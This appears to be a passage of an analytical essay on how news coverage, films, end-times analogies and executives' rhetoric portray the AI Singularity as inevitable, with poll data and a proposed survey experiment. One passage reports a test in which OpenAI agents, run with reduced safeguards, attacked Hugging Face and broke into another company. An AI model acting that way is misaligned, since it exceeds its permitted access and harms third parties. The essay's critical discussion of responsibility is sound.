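The coverage of July 2026 fits this explanation. All seven reports began with remarks by the heads of technology companies, and much of the evidence also came from companies. Shivam, for example, reports an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made some training code run about 52 times faster, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The results are striking, but Anthropic designed the tests and chose which results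 to publish.

Articles that rely on a company's account do not always favour inevitability. Shivam also includes Anthropic's denial of inevitability, and points out that people still chose the safety problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic's account was more cautious than many headlines.

The reports also draw on a small pool of sceptics. Shivam and The Week both took comments from Business Insider. Riemer and Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, appear in The Week and Srugim, and Marcus appears in The Week and Live Science. Journalists around the world were passing on a claim by a few executives and replies from a few academics, so the five reports that include sceptics are not independent investigations.

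Some of those academics blame commercial interest. Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were talking nonsense "just to keep the hype afloat". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued that talk of conscious machines helps companies sell AI products. Companies do benefit from such talk, but that better explains why executives make the claim than why journalists would believe it.

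### Dates and countdowns

A date can make an event sound certain even when the forecaster is unsure it will happen. The question "When will the Singularity happen?" already presupposes that it will. Suppose 100 forecasters answer it, and 40 say "never" while 30 expect it by 2045 and 30 expect it later. A headline could truthfully say that half of the forecasters who gave a date expect the Singularity by 2045, but that is only 30 of the 100. Readers who aren't told about the 40 who said "never" could mistake a minority view for a consensus.

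Ray Kurzweil's 2045 is the best-known predicted date for the singularity, while Stripe referred to "day 119 of the singularity," as if it had already begun. A countdown is appealing because readers can follow it, and each new AI model seems to bring the predicted date closer.

Shivam gives figures that invite this reading. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each gap was roughly 0.4 times as long as the one before. If that continued, the next gaps would last 29, 12 and 5 days, and all the remaining gaps together would add up to:

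73 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 49 days

Anthropic would then release infinitely many models within seven weeks. The actual gap in 2026 averaged about 60 days. Shivam warns that frequent releases do not prove large gains in ability, because version numbers are partly a marketing decision. The trend is easier to remember than this warning, although the warning matters more.

### Waves, horizons and missing people

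Comparing the Singularity to a wave makes it sound inevitable, because people can only ride a wave or get out of its way, whereas they can build, regulate or switch off a machine. Comparing it to an event horizon has the same effect, because nothing can turn back after crossing one. Wallstreetcn uses the event horizon comparison and adds that humans will go from drivers to passengers once AI can improve itself.

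Some images of lost control still leave room for people to act. A passenger can ask the driver to stop, and Jack Clark's image of a racing car that may have no brakes suggests that someone should fit some. The image of a wave or a black hole leaves no room for intervention, because people neither made it nor steer it.

Grammar can have the same effect as metaphor. ABC News writes that "a wave of thousands of job cuts attributed to artificial intelligence" has taken hold in several industries. The sentence leaves out the employers who decided on those cuts. In The Week, by contrast, Marcus describes how "employers boast of using AI to reduce headcount only to quietly rehire humans". His description may be unfair to some employers, but readers can see who made the cuts and that they could reverse them.

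*Method, Mind, and Morality* reports that the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio identified a more general mistake. They argue that debates about risk can confuse the machine's autonomy with that of the people who build and run it, who are also part of the AI system. Riemer and Peter make much the same point about the attack on Hugging Face, saying in Srugim that the phrase "rogue agent" shifts responsibility from poor engineering and management to the technology itself. Crowcroft likewise told Live Science that OpenAI had failed to isolate its test properly.

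These critics are right that OpenAI chose to run the test and was responsible for containing it. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a sentence that mentioned only the managers would also leave out something important. A fair account should mention both the company's decision and the agents' actions, for instance "OpenAI tested its agents with reduced safeguards, and they broke into another company". Headline writers may prefer "AI goes rogue" partly because it is shorter.

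Wording that makes advances in AI sound inevitable is easy to find in popular media, but its effect on readers is harder to establish. Someone who reads about a "wave" of AI may feel helpless, or may barely notice the metaphor.

### Films that start too late

Fiction might also make superhuman AI seem inevitable, because many stories begin after somebody has built it. The audience rarely sees people deciding whether to fund it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes a nuclear war that a machine started. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have ruled people for generations. *Ex Machina* (2014) starts earlier, but the head of a technology company has already built the robot when the main character arrives to test it.

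Films have a dramatic reason to treat a dangerous machine as inevitable, because a treaty that prevented anyone from building it would remove most of the plot. Vernor Vinge had a further reason. He thought that writers could not realistically portray minds greater than their own, so he could write about the world before a Singularity or long after it, but not about the event itself. The characters in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) are a few people left behind after everyone else has vanished, possibly in a Singularity.

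The *Terminator* series shows how the needs of a story can influence whether a film treats an AI catastrophe as inevitable. In the second film (1991), the heroes destroy the research that would have produced the AI that starts the war, and the future seems open. The plot of the third film (2003) depended on the war happening after all, so a character explains that they had only postponed it: "Judgment Day is inevitable." The producers had a good commercial reason for this change, but it is not evidence about AI.

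Such films probably do not make people fatalistic about real AI, because a viewer could just as well take them as a warning and decide that nobody should build the machine. The films may shape what people imagine when they hear the word "Singularity" more than they persuade people that it will happen.

### The likeness to end-times stories

Several critics trace the sense of inevitability to religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argues that popular books on robotics and AI share their main hopes with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, a perfect world will soon replace the present one, and people will live there free of their weak and mortal bodies. The philosopher John Gray says that the Singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths" in which a world-changing event interrupts history. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod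 called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds".

The comparison with religious end-times stories could explain why some people treat the Singularity as certain. In a typical end-times story, God has already decided the outcome. Believers can prepare for it and may try to work out the date, but they cannot prevent it. Kurzweil's talk of "destiny", his date of 2045 and his promise of much longer lives fit this pattern fairly well.

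Other advocates don't fit well into a religious story, where God guarantees the ending and nobody needs to work to make it turn out well. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for supporters of the Singularity, which described it as a secular event that people would have to work for. He then began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and turned to making AI safe.

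Such images also come from outside religion. The Wallstreetcn article ends with a magic lamp that has granted all of humanity's wishes and left people asking what comes next, which is closer to a folk tale than to the Book of Revelation. Writers may simply use stories their readers will recognise.

Even a close likeness would not refute the hypothesis. If astronomers predicted that an asteroid would destroy civilisation on a particular date, they would also be announcing the end of the world, and the right response would be to check their calculations. Kurzweil similarly replies that he bases his predictions on data about computing. The likeness is still a reason to check the data carefully, because people may accept a familiar story on weak evidence.

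### When "inevitable" ends the discussion

People may sometimes call an outcome inevitable because it helps them get their way. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, studied how executives justified the mergers of the telephone company US West with the internet company Qwest, and of AOL with Time Warner. They collected nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases. The mergers had nothing to do with AI, but much of the language resembles how people talk about AI.

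A Qwest board member said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it." Executives at AOL and Time Warner said that the television, the computer and the telephone were inevitably merging, so it made sense for the companies to merge too. Leonardi and Jackson call this technique discursive closure, the communication scholar Stanley Deetz's term for suppressing a disagreement by making it seem that there is nothing to discuss. Presenting a merger as part of technological progress, rather than as a business decision, makes it seem pointless to ask who profits and who loses.

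The table sets out five of the ways in which closure can work, with possible parallels in the debate about AI.

| Mechanism | What happens | In the mergers | Possible parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | Only some people get to speak with authority | Senior executives spoke for everyone | Reports start with the heads of AI companies |
| Naturalization | A social choice looks like a fact of nature | Technology "advanced" by itself | AI as the next stage of evolution |
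| Neutralization | A value judgement looks neutral | Destiny replaced consumer choice | "Someone will build it anyway" |
| Topical avoidance | Awkward subjects do not come up | Executives avoided questions of power | "Has it arrived?" replaces "Who decides?" |
| Legitimation | A decision borrows support from a popular value | The mergers stood for progress | AI will cure diseases |

Leonardi and Jackson noticed that executives contradicted themselves when arguing for the merger of AOL and Time Warner. The executives claimed that the technologies would merge whatever anyone did, but also that this required the two companies to combine. Television did later move largely to the internet, even though AOL and Time Warner split up in 2009. The forecast about technology was therefore roughly right, but the merger was not necessary. Similarly, even if AI were certain to keep improving, it would not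 follow that any particular company had to build superintelligence, or build it quickly.

The study is better evidence of what executives said than of what effect this had. Groups inside and outside the companies opposed both mergers, so the executives' statements did not end the debate. Leonardi and Jackson also chose their three main themes (technology as the cause of change, inevitability and progress) from earlier research before they analysed the articles, which made them more likely to find those themes. Their follow-up, *Technological Grounding* (2009), again describes a "discourse of inevitability" at Qwest, this time used to justify how the merged company would work. Because it reuses the same case, it is not an independent test.

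The debate about AI continued in 2026 despite talk of the Singularity. Within months of Altman's remark, heads of AI companies were publicly discussing how to slow down. But the coverage may have narrowed the debate, since most of the experts journalists quoted discussed whether the Singularity had begun, and far fewer discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence. There were exceptions. Shivam reports the July letter on slowing AI development, ABC News quotes Dario Amodei's call for the power to block unsafe AI, and Marcus says in The Week that people could shut AI off.

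Critics can cause closure too. Someone who dismisses the Singularity as a religion for engineers is disqualifying the speaker instead of answering the argument.

### Does the public think it is inevitable?

The closest evidence is an American poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Very few respondents thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist. A majority expected people to develop superhuman AI, but to take much longer than for expert-level AI.

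The institute describes this as the "perceived inevitability of development", which overstates the finding. People who expect something to happen may still think that a government could prevent it, and some respondents did expect governments or technical obstacles to stop superhuman AI. To measure belief in inevitability, pollsters would have to ask whether anyone *could* stop its development. Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Many Americans therefore seem to expect very capable machines without expecting an intelligence explosion.

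The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* suggests that respondents were not resigned to superhuman AI. Thirty per cent thought that nobody should ever develop it, and two-thirds thought that advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The institute has an interest in such results and calls for more surveys by independent researchers.

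Polls by organisations that do not campaign on AI also suggest that Americans want more control over it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

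These results count against the idea that most people have given up, but they don't show how believing in inevitability affects support for regulation. People might want regulation while doubting that it will work. Support might also be higher if fewer people expected superhuman AI.

Surveys of why people support slowing or regulating AI have mostly focused on beliefs other than whether it is inevitable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who saw AI as riskier were considerably more likely to support slowing it down or banning advanced forms of it. Age, income and other demographic differences mattered much less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, opened with questions about how risky and how predictable people thought AI was, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others, but none about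 whether anyone could stop it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling advanced AI inevitable changes support for regulating it. Researchers could test this fairly simply by randomly giving people one of two articles with the same facts, one saying that superhuman AI "will arrive" and the other that companies "are trying to build" it. About 1,600 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points in support for regulation.

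The researchers should ask about bans and safety rules separately. Someone who becomes convinced that superhuman AI is coming may see no point in a ban but support safety rules more strongly, much as people who cannot prevent an earthquake still want strong buildings. If the researchers asked only about "regulation", these effects could cancel out and the results could show no change, even if the word "inevitable" had persuaded many readers to stop asking whether anyone should build superhuman AI.
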